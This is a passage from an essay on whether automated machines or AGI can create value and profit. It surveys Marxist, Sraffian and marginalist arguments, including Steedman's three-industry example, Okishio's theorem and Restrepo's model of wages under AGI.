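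Ross uses Einstein to illustrate the difference. Special relativity transformed industry, so by Wright's reasoning Einstein was a tremendous source of profit. Ross says that for Marx only Einstein's paid work at the patent office contributed. The example is imperfect, because the Swiss patent office was a government department and Marx did not think that state employees produced surplus value. But it does show that talent has little to do with whether a person's work produces it. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* makes the related point that Marxists have traditionally treated mental and manual work alike as abstract labour. On that view, there is no more reason to think that a machine creates value when it does mental work than when it does manual work.

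Wright had already considered the appeal to social relations and called it dogmatic, because it restates the theory that the taxi experiment puts in doubt. Ross answers that Marx did not invent the abstraction. When people exchange corn for iron, they treat two things with different uses as equal. Marx asked what the two have in common and concluded that it was labour.

But corn and iron may have things in common besides labour. Renaud and Cockshott imagine measuring the value of every product by the oil needed, directly or indirectly, to make it. If producing a barrel of oil uses up a third of a barrel, the surplus is two-thirds of a barrel. The spinner's surplus over his upkeep has the same form. Steel or electricity could serve as the measure just as well. Renaud and Cockshott prefer labour because they think it predicts prices better than the alternatives, which is an empirical claim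 rather than a definition. Even if they are right, they have shown only that labour has a special role in economies that employ workers.

Gil Schaeffer made a similar objection in a letter to Cosmonaut, accusing Marx of keeping "two sets of accounting books". If a machine takes 500 days of labour to build and helps to make 500,000 goods, Marx adds only 1.44 minutes of labour to each good. Schaeffer applies the same calculation to a worker whose lifetime upkeep takes 500 days of labour and who also makes 500,000 goods, and again gets 1.44 minutes per good, with no surplus. Marx argues that a worker can work for longer than it takes to produce his upkeep, but Schaeffer points out that nobody would buy a machine unless it too gave back more than it cost.

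Ross says that Schaeffer has mistaken a surplus of products for a surplus of value. A good machine saves more labour than went into building it, but in Marx's theory the saving makes the product cheaper. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that only human hours count. Schaeffer's calculation shows that the physical facts of production do not require that assumption.

### Why nobody makes workers for profit

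Ross's stronger argument concerns competition. If a robot produces goods that sell for more than the robot cost, investors will order more robots, the goods will become more plentiful, and their price will fall until the extra profit is gone. A firm with a monopoly on the robot can keep its price up, but Ross argues that it is then only taking profit from its competitors.

He then supposes that the robot can reproduce itself. It works ten hours a day, spends four maintaining and reproducing itself, and makes a widget in the other six. Ross argues that competition would push the price of the widget to zero, because the robot costs nothing to produce. Its owner would have plenty of widgets but no profit from selling them. Ross calls this slavery rather than capitalism, and says a slave produces no surplus value either.

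The zero price depends on two assumptions that Ross does not state. Materials and land for robots must also be free, and owners must keep building robots until they earn no return. Marx's own prices of production are higher, since they equal cost plus the average profit. Competition among employers might also be expected to raise wages until employers made no profit from human workers. Ross says this does not happen because workers have nothing to sell but their labour power and must accept unequal terms.

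Another defence of the distinction is that a firm that sees a profit in robots can order more of them, which it cannot do with workers. George Caffentzis, an American philosopher who defends Marx's view of machines, calls labour power a commodity of a special kind in *En letras de sangre y fuego*, the Spanish edition of his essays. Families produce it, largely through women's unpaid work, and they decide for themselves whether to have children. He mentions one exception: after the United States banned the import of slaves in 1808, slave owners tried to breed new ones. Where nobody can produce workers for sale, extra profit does not lead to a larger supply that would eliminate it, so the gap between what workers add and what they cost can persist.

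This argument would still apply to an AI that matched every human skill, as long as a company owned it and could order another. Marx's own writing on slavery complicates the argument, though. In the German text of the chapter on the working day in *Capital Volume One*, he says that once Southern plantations were producing cotton for export, their aim became the production of surplus value itself. If slaves who worked for the world market could produce surplus value, the fact that a machine is owned does not settle whether it could too.

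Caffentzis also stresses that workers can refuse to work. They can delay the sale of their labour power by striking, and they can leave a bad job. Wright answers the argument from refusal by saying that machines stop too, when they break down or when a failsafe cuts in. The comparison is weak, because a machine that breaks down is not trying to get better terms. But refusal explains the struggle over wages better than it explains why an hour of work creates value when nobody refuses. Refusal may not remain unique to humans either. Renaud and Cockshott suspect that robots able to replace people in every task would have as complex an inner life as people do, and would rebel. Wright expects that machines equal to us would not take our orders.

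### An AI that works for a wage

Marx held that labour power can be on sale only if its seller owns it, sells it for a limited time, and has nothing else to sell. A company's robot fails the first condition. Marx also assumed that the seller would be human, but Kjøsen dropped this assumption. In a 2018 essay and again in *Inhuman Power*, he argued that an AGI could in principle supply labour power, and that capitalism without human beings is therefore conceivable.

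The third chapter of *Inhuman Power* builds the case by attacking Marx's belief in human uniqueness. According to Khreiche, it draws on animal studies and on the 2016 victory of the program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol, which the book treats as a challenge to the idea that only people are creative. If AGI arrived, the book suggests, humanity might become "outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital". In the interview *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, Justie asked Dyer-Witheford about the same theme. He replied that Marx knew only the steam-driven factory and so could think of machines as "dead labour" that living workers had to set in motion. AI, he said, raises the possibility that machines stop being a supplement to living labour and become the main thing, and that the border between the two collapses. He expected capital to marginalise its workforce slowly,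 over centuries.

Other readings of Marx make the idea less strange. Schröter (2021), in *Critical Transhumanist Aesthetics?*, draws on Marx's description of value as an "automatic subject" to argue that people were never in charge under capitalism. If capital's growth drives the system, it may matter little whether the workers are human. Renaud and Cockshott point out that companies already count as legal persons, though they are not human. Trading algorithms already enter into contracts. Renaud and Cockshott conclude that a computer could in principle play the capitalist's part, and the same reasoning seems to apply to the worker's part.

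If the robot in Wright's taxi example owned itself, received the £100 a day that used to go to its maker, and spent the money on electricity and parts, it would be selling its labour power and living on its wages. By Ross's criteria, the company's £40 would then be surplus value again. In Song's model, if AGI received the same wage of 1 per task as the human workers, total surplus value would stay at 120 however many of the 100 tasks it did.

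Only the name on the £100 payment has changed, while the taxi, the fares and the company's bank balance are the same. A sceptic could fairly ask what surplus value explains if a change in legal ownership can create it. Ross could reply that freeing a slave has the same effect in the theory, since he thinks value depends on who must sell what to whom. That defence is consistent, but Ross would have to give up any claim that only humans can create value.

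A self-owning AI would still differ from a human worker in a way that affects the theory, because it could be copied. If anybody could copy it and sell the copies, investors would multiply it as they would any other machine, and Ross's argument about competition would apply again. If the AI alone could make copies of itself, each job might soon have a great many applicants, and pay could fall close to the cost of electricity and hardware. Employers would then keep almost all the value the AI's work added.

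It is also unclear what an hour of an AI's work would be. Suppose a report takes a person ten hours and an AI 36 seconds. Once the AI's method became normal, the report would be worth 36 seconds of labour, or 72 if most firms ran the same program on chips half as fast. In Marx's theory, goods also have more value when people normally take longer to make them, but those workers give up the extra hours of their lives. Marx never had to ask whether an AI gives up anything by running for longer, and without an answer it is hard to say why its hours should measure value at all.

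## Prices and profit in an economy without workers

Whether an AI's hours count as labour matters to the theory of profit only if profit depends on labour. Another group of economists, who also start from Ricardo, deny that it does. In their view, an economy makes a profit when it produces more goods than it uses up, and the owners of its capital receive the part of this surplus that workers do not. If there are no workers, the owners receive the whole surplus.

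### Ten machines that make twelve

The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev made this argument in 1898, in an essay on Ricardo's theory of value. The Marxist economist Michael Roberts, who rejects it, summarises it in a book passage that the blog post *Michael Roberts: Total Automation under Capitalism* (2018) reproduces. Imagine ten machines that run without workers and wear out in making 12 new ones. If a machine sells for p and the rate of profit is r, then:

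10p × (1 + r) = 12p

If ten machines wear out making twelve new ones, their owner gains two machines, a profit rate of 20% whatever a machine sells for. The calculation includes no labour. If the ten machines made only nine, the owner could not make a profit at any price.

The calculation is this simple because the economy uses and makes the same good. When an economy turns trucks and wheat into steel and bread, there is no obvious way to subtract the inputs from the outputs. Kurz (2018) explains in *Marx and the "Law of Value"* that this is why the classical economists needed a theory of value. The rate of profit compares the surplus with the capital, and because the two consist of different goods, the economists had to express both in a common unit. Ricardo and Marx used hours of labour.

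Dmitriev generally calculated the cost of a good by tracing it back to wages paid at earlier dates and adding the profit accumulated since. *The evolution of the theory of value* points out a weakness in this method. If all costs are ultimately wages, the rate of profit has no ceiling as wages approach zero. An employer who pays £100 in wages and sells the product a year later for £120 earns 20%, but if he had paid only £1, he would have earned 11,900%. If every stage of production also uses up goods, however, some cost remains even when wages are zero, so there is a maximum rate of profit. Marx had understood this, and Kurz notes that the Italian economist Piero Sraffa counted it among Marx's major achievements.

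### Sraffa's equations

Sraffa's *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* (1960) showed how to handle an economy with many goods. Economists who take this approach are usually called "neo-Ricardians". According to HET Website's *Vladimir Karpovich Dmitriev*, Sraffa also rediscovered Dmitriev, whom historians now regard as the first neo-Ricardian.

Sraffa wrote one equation for each industry, in which the cost of inputs, plus profit on that cost at the general rate, plus wages, equals sales. Suppose there are three industries, and we know what each one uses and makes and what goods a worker can buy with the wage. The unknowns are then three prices and the rate of profit. Only relative prices matter, so we can set one price equal to 1, which leaves three equations in three unknowns.

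The equations give the prices and the rate of profit together. Marx first calculated the rate of profit from labour values, then used it to calculate prices of production. Kurz objects that this method generally gives the wrong rate, because a rate of profit calculated in labour hours differs from one calculated in prices. He adds that labour values are the prices that would hold if workers received the whole surplus and profit were zero.

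In a 1928 note that Kurz quotes, Sraffa called Marx's idea that human labour has a special gift of determining value a "purely mystical conception". He did not deny that people differ from horses and machines, but he thought prices depended only on the goods used up in employing them, such as food for workers, fodder for horses or fuel for machines.

### Steedman's three industries

Ian Steedman (1985), in *Robots and Capitalism: A Clarification*, applied this method to Morris-Suzuki's claim that automated firms need human programmers as a source of surplus value. His example has three industries, and only the software industry employs anyone:

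| Industry | Software used | Hardware used | Labour | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 1 | L | 5 software |
| Hardware | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 hardware |
| Consumption good | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 consumption good |

The industries together use up five units of software and eight of hardware, which is exactly what they make. One consumption good is left over, and it is the economy's whole net product. Employers pay wages at the end of the period, which we can take to be a year. With prices in consumption goods, pₛ for software and pₕ for hardware, and a wage of w, the equations are:

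- Software: (pₛ + pₕ)(1 + r) + wL = 5pₛ
- Hardware: (3pₛ + 5pₕ)(1 + r) = 8pₕ
- Consumption good: (pₛ + 2pₕ)(1 + r) = 1

Suppose first that software needs one hour of labour and that the wage is half a consumption good. The rate of profit is then 13.31%, software costs about 0.226 and hardware about 0.328. The consumption good embodies one hour of labour, because one hour of work produces the net product. The worker gets half of the good, so surplus value is half an hour.

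Marx's method gives a rate of profit of 11.5%, compared with 13.3% in prices. Each unit of software or hardware embodies a third of an hour of labour, so the 13 units that the economy uses up embody 4.33 hours. The rate is the half-hour of surplus value divided by those 4.33 hours.

Now suppose that software needs no labour, so L = 0 and surplus value is zero. Write x for 1 + r. The software equation becomes (pₛ + pₕ)x = 5pₛ, which gives pₕ/pₛ = (5 − x)/x. The hardware equation gives pₕ/pₛ = 3x/(8 − 5x). Both ratios must be the same, so:

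(5 − x)(8 − 5x) = 3x²

2x² − 33x + 40 = 0

The solutions are x ≈ 1.3173 and x ≈ 15.18. The larger would make one price negative, so the rate of profit is 31.73%. A unit of hardware then costs 2.80 times as much as a unit of software, and the third equation gives prices of about 0.115 for software and 0.322 for hardware.

| Industry | Cost of inputs | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.437 | 0.576 | 0.139 |
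| Hardware | 1.955 | 2.576 | 0.620 |
| Consumption good | 0.759 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| **Total** | **3.152** | **4.152** | **1.000** |

Total profit equals the value of one unit of the consumption good, which is what the economy has left to sell after replacing its software and hardware. The owners of the three industries can therefore buy all of it with their profits, though this does not show that they would want to.

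The equations also show what happens on the way to full automation, if the wage stays at half a consumption good an hour:

| Hours of labour | Surplus value (hours) | Rate of profit in labour values | Rate of profit in prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 17.3% | 21.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 21.9% | 29.6% |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 31.7% |

Surplus value shrinks towards zero, as Marx and Mandel predicted, but the rate of profit rises in both columns. It rises even in labour values because the software and hardware also embody less labour, so the capital shrinks along with the surplus value. The rate recovers in Song's figures for the same reason, once the old machinery is excluded. In the last row, only the rate in prices is still defined.

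The 31.73% also has a physical meaning. Suppose the software industry runs at 1.073 times the scale in Steedman's table and the hardware industry at the original scale. Together they use up 4.07 units of software and 6.07 of hardware, and they make 5.37 of software and 8 of hardware, which is 31.7% more of each than they use up. In these proportions, the economy is a version of Dmitriev's machines with two kinds of machine. Sraffa called such proportions the Standard system.

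*Solving the Reswitching Paradox in the Sraffian Theory of Capital* (2019) gives the general formula for the maximum rate of profit, R = 1/λ − 1. Here λ (lambda) is the dominant eigenvalue of the table of inputs per unit of output. It equals the share of output that must go back into production when goods are produced in the right proportions. In Steedman's example, λ is about 0.759, so R is again 31.7%.

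This profit would survive competition between owners. If they reinvested everything and kept the proportions right, the stock of software and hardware could grow by 31.7% a year. Both would become more plentiful, but a unit of hardware would still exchange for 2.8 units of software, and the rate of profit would stay the same. Competition would therefore not make the output free, although Ross expected it to in the case of his self-reproducing robot. But Steedman's example leaves out land and ore. If growth made these scarce, their owners could charge more rent, and the rate of profit would fall for the reason Ricardo gave for farmland.

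### Okishio's theorem

Steedman removes the worker from his example and changes nothing else. In practice, firms usually replace workers with additional machines, and Marx thought this drove the rate of profit down. In his 1961 article *Technical Changes and the Rate of Profit*, Nobuo Okishio proved that if competition equalises rates of profit and real wages stay the same, a new method that cuts costs at current prices cannot lower the general rate. It raises the rate if the industry adopting it makes goods that workers consume or that are used, directly or indirectly, to produce those goods.

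A firm that adopts a cheaper method earns more than the general rate of profit until its rivals copy the method. The product then becomes cheaper, which cuts costs for the industries that use it. Workers can buy the same goods as before for less money, so employers do not have to raise real wages. Once rates of profit are equal again, the general rate is higher than before.

Steedman's example can illustrate how automation affects the general rate of profit. In the economy with one hour of labour, suppose somebody invents a way to make five units of software with no worker, using one unit of software and two of hardware. At existing prices, the old method costs a firm 1.054 consumption goods in inputs and wages, while the new one costs 0.883. The new method is still cheaper after adding 13.3% profit on its larger capital, so firms adopt it. Once prices adjust, the general rate of profit rises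 from 13.3% to 17.1%. If the new method needed three units of hardware, adopting it would lower the general rate to 7.3%, but it would cost 1.211, so no firm would choose it.

Real wages don't have to stay the same. In Marx's example of the innovator, they rose because the money wage stayed the same while the article became cheaper, and the rate of profit fell. *Marx after Okishio* (2022) derives conditions under which workers keep the rate of exploitation constant and a cost-cutting method then lowers the general rate of profit. This gives Marx's law another foundation, but it depends on workers being able to win higher pay, so it doesn't explain why profit would fall once nobody has a job.

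The proof also assumes that firms judge new methods at prices that have settled. Nakatani and Hagiwara point out that real firms use the prices they see. If hardware temporarily sold for 0.20 instead of 0.328, the method with three units of hardware would look cheaper than hiring a worker, and firms that committed to it would end up with the lower rate of profit.

Other Marxists object to the equations themselves, because the equations give a good the same price as an input and as an output. These Marxists instead value inputs at the price the firm paid for them. *The Okishio Theorem: An Obituary* accepts the matrix algebra behind the theorem but denies that it supports the usual conclusion about profit. Freeman's *A general refutation of Okishio's theorem* argues that the result fails when prices change over time.

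Suppose the owner of Dmitriev's machines buys ten for £100 each and uses them up making 12 new ones. If the price then falls to £83.33, the new machines sell for £1,000, which is what he spent. He has 20% more machines to sell than he bought, but he makes no profit. *Implications of a Purely Mechanized Economy*, on heteconomist, sets out the view that this must happen without labour, because machines add to the value of their output only what their owner paid for them. It concludes that a fully mechanised economy would have a physical surplus but no profit.

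This claim is about money prices, not definitions. Prices would have to fall by a sixth every year to cancel the profit, and nothing about the machines makes that happen, since their price in pounds also depends on the supply of money. Even if prices did fall that fast, the owner could buy 12 machines with the money that used to buy 10, which is still a 20% return in goods.

### Whether software is exploited too

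Marx's argument that profit comes from workers rests partly on the fact that they produce more than they consume. In Steedman's economy with one hour of labour, the worker receives half a consumption good, which takes half an hour to make. Replacing one hour of labour therefore requires half an hour of labour.

The same calculation works for software. The hardware industry uses three units of software and makes three more units of hardware than it uses, so a unit of hardware embodies one unit of software. A consumption good embodies three, one directly and two through its hardware. To make five units of software, the industry uses one unit of software, one of hardware and the half consumption good that its worker eats. Counted in software, that is 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5 units, or 0.7 for each unit it makes. The same method gives the other figures in this table:

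| Amount of itself needed to replace one unit | With one hour of labour | With no labour |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.50 | – |
| Software | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Hardware | 0.84 | 0.72 |

Every figure is below 1, so each of them gives more than is used to produce it. By this measure, the owners exploit software and hardware as well as workers. Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis published this argument in 1981 and John Roemer in 1982, and economists call the general result the generalised commodity exploitation theorem. In a simple economy like Steedman's, profit is positive if and only if labour is exploited, and the same is true of any other basic commodity. Sraffa called a commodity **basic** if every industry needs it, directly or indirectly, as every industry here needs software.

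Workers can still have a complaint if the theorem is true. The worker gives up an hour of her life and sees half the product go to somebody else, while software loses nothing. That is a reason to care more about the exploitation of people, but it doesn't show that their labour is the source of profit. The same calculation, which was supposed to prove that, works just as well for software. In the last column, software and hardware are the only things left to exploit, and the rate of profit is higher than before.

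### What Roberts and Arthur dispute

Roberts (2018) calls Dmitriev's example "irrelevant". He argues that the two extra machines are use value, and that under capitalism a good must also have exchange value, which an owner realises by selling it. In the book passage, Roberts adds that if machines could create value, so could animals, the forces of nature and even sunspots, and nobody could determine value any more. He also objects that different use values cannot be added up.

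Sraffa's equations deal with both objections as far as prices are concerned. They add up different goods using the prices at which every industry earns the same rate of profit. Sunspots don't appear in the equations because no industry has to buy or replace them. If value means labour time, Roberts is right that Dmitriev's machines create none, and Steedman, who puts surplus value at zero, agrees. They disagree about whether profit requires surplus value.

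In a 2016 article in the *Weekly Worker*, Roberts also predicted that goods made by robots that other robots had made would cost nothing. Profitability would tend to zero, and the owners would consume the output, as he says the slave owners of ancient Rome did. He compares this to a slave economy and says it would no longer be capitalism.

That prediction depends on who owns the industries. Robot-made goods would take no labour, but in Steedman's economy a consumption good still uses up a unit of software and two of hardware. If a different person owns each industry, the software owner has to sell four of the five units and buy a unit of hardware, and the other owners have to trade too. They need prices, and if one industry were more profitable than the others, owners would move their capital into it. The owner could consume the product without selling anything, as Roberts describes, only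 if a single person or family owned all three industries. Roberts imagines a hundred people on a planet run by robots, where trade ends because one person owns the best robots and takes everything, not because nobody works.

In *Re: Kliman's Draft EEA paper*, a post to a mailing list of political economists, the Marxist philosopher Chris Arthur (1998) accepted Steedman's result ("The numbers are fine") but disputed its interpretation. He thought the owners' income was quasi-rent, not profit. Arthur explained that true rent comes from the scarcity of privately owned natural resources, whereas people can always build another automated factory. The factory owner's income is therefore a return on the capital invested, which is why Steedman calls it profit. Arthur still compared it to rent because owners would receive it simply for owning the factories, as landlords do for owning land.

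Arthur thinks an economy without workers lacks two relations that define capitalism: people transforming nature by their own work, and capital struggling with workers to get more out of them. He allows that the automated system might even develop new products on its own. He says owners would share the surplus according to the size of their capital and how long it was tied up, which is the uniform rate of profit in Steedman's equations.

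So Arthur and Steedman expect the same prices and the same incomes. An owner who dismissed the last worker would see no sign of a crisis in the accounts. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom the blog post also quotes, wrote that future capitalists "will not find their profits drying up" at that point. Arthur's distinction matters for the question of what entitles owners to their income. An employer can say that he organised the work of others, and Marx answered that he was taking part of what they made. Neither argument applies to the owner of a factory that runs and renews itself, because it has no workers. Sraffa's equations do not settle the question either, since they would give the same prices whoever owned the factory.

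## Value as usefulness and scarcity: the marginal-utility account

Sraffa's equations contain no buyers. In them, the consumption good in Steedman's economy has a price because making it uses up software and hardware, and demand for it is assumed. In the early 1870s, William Stanley Jevons in England, Carl Menger in Austria and Léon Walras in Switzerland had separately explained a good's price by what one more unit is worth to the person who buys it. Their explanation applies to a phone made in a factory with no workers in the same way as to any other phone.

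### What one more unit is worth

Ricardo had observed that water is indispensable but that ordinarily nothing can be obtained in exchange for it. Jevons (1871), in *The Theory of Political Economy*, explained this by distinguishing a good's total utility from its "final degree of utility", the benefit of the last small amount a person adds, which economists now call marginal utility. A quart of water a day keeps a person alive, and a few gallons more are useful for cooking and washing. Beyond that, extra water hardly matters, and too much is a nuisance. People usually have so much water that another gallon is worth almost nothing to them, although they could not live without water. Diamonds are much less useful in total, but they are so rare that even the last one on the market goes to somebody who wants it badly.

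Menger (1871), in *Principles of Economics*, illustrated the rule with numbers. Suppose a person has ten needs that a good can satisfy, ranked in importance from 10 to 1, and has seven units. He satisfies the needs ranked 10 to 4. If he lost any one unit, he would give up the need ranked 4, so each unit is worth 4 to him. With five units, each would be worth 6, and with one it would be worth 10.

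Menger also imagined a man on a rocky island with a single spring. While thousands of pails run into the sea every day, a pail of water has no value to him. If the spring yields only 90 pails and he could use 100, a pail is worth about 1, because without it he would lose part of his flower garden or a pet's drink. At 40 pails his health depends on each one, and a pail is worth about 6. At 20 his life depends on each one, and a pail is worth 10, though nobody has worked on the spring.

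Walras wrote in *Elements of Pure Economics* (1874) that a good's value tends to rise when people demand more of it or sellers offer less. He considered this a scientific truth, like a theorem of geometry. His main contribution was to analyse all markets together, so that the price of each good depends on the prices of the others.

Jevons thought labour affects value only indirectly, by changing how much of a good there is. A ship nobody found a use for would be worth only its materials, however much work had gone into it. "In commerce bygones are for ever bygones," he wrote. Menger made the same point in a passage quoted in the blog post *Carl Menger and the Labor Theory of Value (Part II)*, where he says a diamond's value doesn't depend on whether somebody found it by accident or dug it out with a thousand days of labour.

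Marx could have accepted the example, since he counted only the time it normally takes to find a diamond. But Menger also denied that the labour needed to reproduce a good determines its value.

Cost still matters in this account, because it determines how much firms supply. They keep producing as long as buyers will pay at least the cost of another unit, and competition brings the price down to that cost. The cost is what the inputs could have earned elsewhere. In Jevons's example, a farmer who ploughs up pasture that earns £2 an acre to grow wheat has to count the £2 as a cost of the wheat. Jevons applies the same reasoning to a worker who could earn six shillings a day in another trade, and concludes that wages are the effect, not the cause, of the value of what workers make. The account treats land, labour and machines the same way, so it needs no separate theory for production without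 labour.

### Böhm-Bawerk's objections and Hilferding's reply

Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, a follower of Menger, used these ideas against Marx in *Karl Marx and the Close of His System* (1896). Marx had argued that corn and iron can exchange as equals only because both contain labour. Böhm-Bawerk objected that Marx had considered only products of labour and left out other things people buy and sell, such as land and standing timber. He added that goods share other properties, such as being scarce relative to demand. Marx had set usefulness aside because exchange ignores the particular use of each good. Böhm-Bawerk replied that exchange also ignores the particular kind of labour, so if labour in general remains after this, usefulness in general should remain too.

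Böhm-Bawerk also attacked Marx's step from values to prices of production. In Marx's table of five industries, the differences between price and value add up to zero. Marx took this as a sign that the law of value still holds for the economy as a whole. Böhm-Bawerk answered that the law was supposed to explain why one good exchanges for a certain quantity of another, and a total for all goods cannot explain that.

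Böhm-Bawerk's third objection concerned skill. If a sculptor's day of work exchanges for five days of a stone-breaker's, Marx would count the sculptor's day as five days of simple labour, and say that a social process fixes the proportion without the producers' knowledge. Böhm-Bawerk pointed out that this process is exchange itself. Marx would then be using prices to work out the quantities of labour that are supposed to explain prices.

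Rudolf Hilferding, a Marxist doctor who later became Germany's finance minister, replied in 1904. He argued that Böhm-Bawerk had started from one person's relation to a thing, which varies from person to person and cannot explain a social fact. Marx's subject, he said, was how a society of independent producers divides up its work, and labour matters to value because it connects these producers. Hilferding therefore thought the equal totals were informative, because they showed that trade only redistributes a profit that workers have already produced.

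Hilferding offered a way to convert skilled labour into simple labour that avoids circularity by not relying on prices. Training takes labour, both the teacher's and the learner's, and the skilled worker passes it on in later work. If a sculptor's training takes 10,000 hours of labour in all and she then works for 40,000, each of her hours counts as 1.25 hours of simple labour. For each to count as five, the training would have to take 160,000 hours. Hilferding's method doesn't explain high pay that comes from rare talent, which Jevons treated as a kind of rent.

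Marginal utility has its own measurement problem. Jevons admitted that a good's price is "the only test we have" of its usefulness to a buyer. If economists infer a good's worth from what people pay, they can't then use that worth to explain why people paid that much. They can test the theory by observing how much people buy when the price changes, and they can also test whether labour times predict prices.

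The two positions differ more clearly under full automation. Hilferding's defence is about how producers divide their labour, so it does not apply to prices in an economy where nobody works. Goods there can still be scarce relative to what people want, and on Böhm-Bawerk's account that is enough for them to have a price.

### When supply costs nothing

Suppose a buyer would pay £10 for the first unit of some good, £6 for a second, £3 for a third and £1 for a fourth. The table shows what happens if competing firms can supply each unit for £2, and what happens if automation cuts that cost to nothing. In the last column the good still costs nothing to make, but one firm has a patent on it and charges the single price that earns it the most.

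| | Costs £2, competing firms | Costs nothing, competing firms | Costs nothing, one patent holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | £2 | £0 | £6 |
| Units bought | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Worth to the buyer | £19 | £20 | £16 |
| Buyer pays | £6 | £0 | £12 |
| Buyer's gain after paying | £13 | £20 | £4 |

At £2 the buyer stops after three units, because the fourth is worth only £1 to her. When the price falls to zero she takes the fourth as well, so the good's total value to her rises while its exchange value disappears. National accounts would record sales of £6 in the first case and nothing in the second, although she is better off in the second. They would record £12 in the last column, where she benefits least and pays the most. The patent holder could sell four units at £1, but that would bring in only £4.

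Seventeenth-century writers had already noticed that people may pay less in total for a larger supply. Jevons discussed an estimate, published by Charles Davenant and usually credited to the statistician Gregory King, of how the price of corn responds to a bad harvest. In this estimate, a harvest a tenth below normal raises the price by 30%, and a harvest half the normal size raises it to about 5.5 times its usual level, so half a harvest would sell for about 2.75 times as much as a whole one. Jevons could not say how accurate the estimate was. He also cited the economist Thomas Tooke, who reckoned that English farmers gained £7 million a year in 1795 and 1796 because the wheat crop was an eighth short.

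Suppose a second person needs the good just as much but has no income. At £2 a unit, firms sell three units to the first buyer and none to her, as they would if she didn't exist, so the price doesn't reflect her need. At a price of zero, she can take four units like anybody else. Her lack of income therefore excludes her only from goods that still cost something.

The £10 and £6 in the example measure what a buyer will pay, which depends on her income as well as her need. Jevons noted that a penny matters much more to a family living on £50 a year than to one with £1,000, and he claimed that exchange brings the greatest benefit only "so far as is consistent with the inequality of wealth". If the second person received £6, she could buy three units and the firms' sales would double.

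### What stays scarce

An automated factory still needs land, electricity and materials. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Keyun Ruan, a researcher at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, lists energy, land, minerals, computing infrastructure, human attention and care among the things that could stay scarce after AGI. Ruan also includes goods that people want because others can't have them.

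Suppose robots can build houses at no cost in a town where four households would pay £10,000, £6,000, £3,000 and £1,000 a year for a home. If there are four building sites, competition between their owners keeps rents close to zero, because no other household wants a site. If there are only two, the rent for each settles between £3,000 and £6,000. Below £3,000 a third household would want one, and above £6,000 only one household would. The whole price of housing then goes to the landowners, who did no work.

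The owners receive the rent because they can keep others off their sites. Jevons wrote that "Property is only another name for monopoly", and that competition among people who own the same kind of thing limits what each can charge. With three sites and three owners, the rent could not exceed £3,000 per site. A single owner of all three sites would earn more by leaving one empty and charging two households £6,000 each.

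How long a scarcity lasts depends on its cause. Land in the centre of a town stays scarce because nobody can make more of it. A high price for computing power or electricity encourages firms to build more data centres and power stations until the extra profit has gone. The scarcity of an idea comes from the law. Once somebody has written a program or designed a drug, copying it costs little, but a patent or copyright keeps the price up until it expires or a rival finds another way to do the job.

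An economy with no workers could therefore have a great deal of exchange value or very little. If competing firms could make most things from materials and energy that were nearly free, output would be large but sales revenue would be small. If a few people owned the land, power stations and patents, buyers would pay them for access, and they would receive the income that once went to workers.

### What a replaceable worker earns

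In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, argues that competition would not push wages to zero even if machines could do everything workers do, because the machines need computing power that could be used for something else. He assumes that AGI can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the total supply of computing power grows without limit.

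Suppose a unit of computing power adds £1 a day to output, and it takes 100 units to do an accountant's work. An employer who hires the accountant frees 100 units for other work, which adds £100 a day to output. Competing employers will therefore pay her £100 a day. They won't pay more, because above that it is cheaper to use the computing power.

Now suppose the economy has 1,000 such accountants and no other workers. Its output is £1 for each unit of computing power, plus the £100 a day that each accountant adds:

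| Units of computing power | Output a day | Wages a day | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | £1.1 million | £100,000 | 9.1% |
| 10 million | £10.1 million | £100,000 | 1.0% |
| 100 million | £100.1 million | £100,000 | 0.1% |

The wage stays at £100 while the economy grows ninetyfold, and nearly all of the growth goes to the owners of computing power. Better software changes the wage only if it reduces the computing power needed for some kinds of work more than for others. If it halved the computing power needed for every kind of work, each unit of computing power would produce twice as much and the accountant would still earn £100. If it halved only the amount needed for accounting, her wage would fall.

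Restrepo's figures suggest how far the labour share could drop. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, and the long-run limit for computers at perhaps 10⁵⁴. At that limit, all human brains together would provide a negligible share of total computing capacity. On the same figures, though, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of today's computers. If replacing a person took as much computing power as a brain has, the labour share would remain high until computing power had grown enormously.

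In Restrepo's model, people may keep some jobs permanently. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy and food, logistics and science. AGI eventually does all of this work, though people may do some of it too. Other work, such as hospitality, the arts and judging court cases, is supplementary because growth can continue without more of it. Firms may leave supplementary work to people, but only while people cost less than the computing power that would replace them, so these wages also have a ceiling.

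The move to such an economy could be abrupt. Suppose an accountant earns £300 because no machine can do her work. If computing power is plentiful and only a method is missing, her pay falls to £100 when somebody finds one. If computing power is scarce, firms automate more gradually, and workers have time to move to other tasks.

Restrepo also claims that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He argues that workers as a group could always return to producing in the old way and make as much as they used to. If that were more than their work now adds to the economy, moving them would raise total output. But competitive markets already maximise output, so workers must now add at least as much as they used to earn. Individual workers can still earn less, like the accountant in the example, whose pay fell by two-thirds.

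The argument also requires computing power and labour to be the only scarce inputs, as Restrepo says. Workers who went back to the old methods would need land and energy. If a data centre would pay more in rent for a farm than the value of what workers could produce on it, the owner would rent the land to the data centre. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would rise in any case, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But many people own their labour and no land. For them, a fall in wages would be a loss even if rents rose by more.

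### Goods people want a person to make

Restrepo treats a preference for human workers as adding to the computing power needed to replace them. A patient may value a therapist's human touch, but he argues that a tireless AI with the skills of the best therapists, available at any hour, could make up for its absence. If providing such an AI takes a great deal of computing power, human therapists keep their jobs and earn high but still limited wages.

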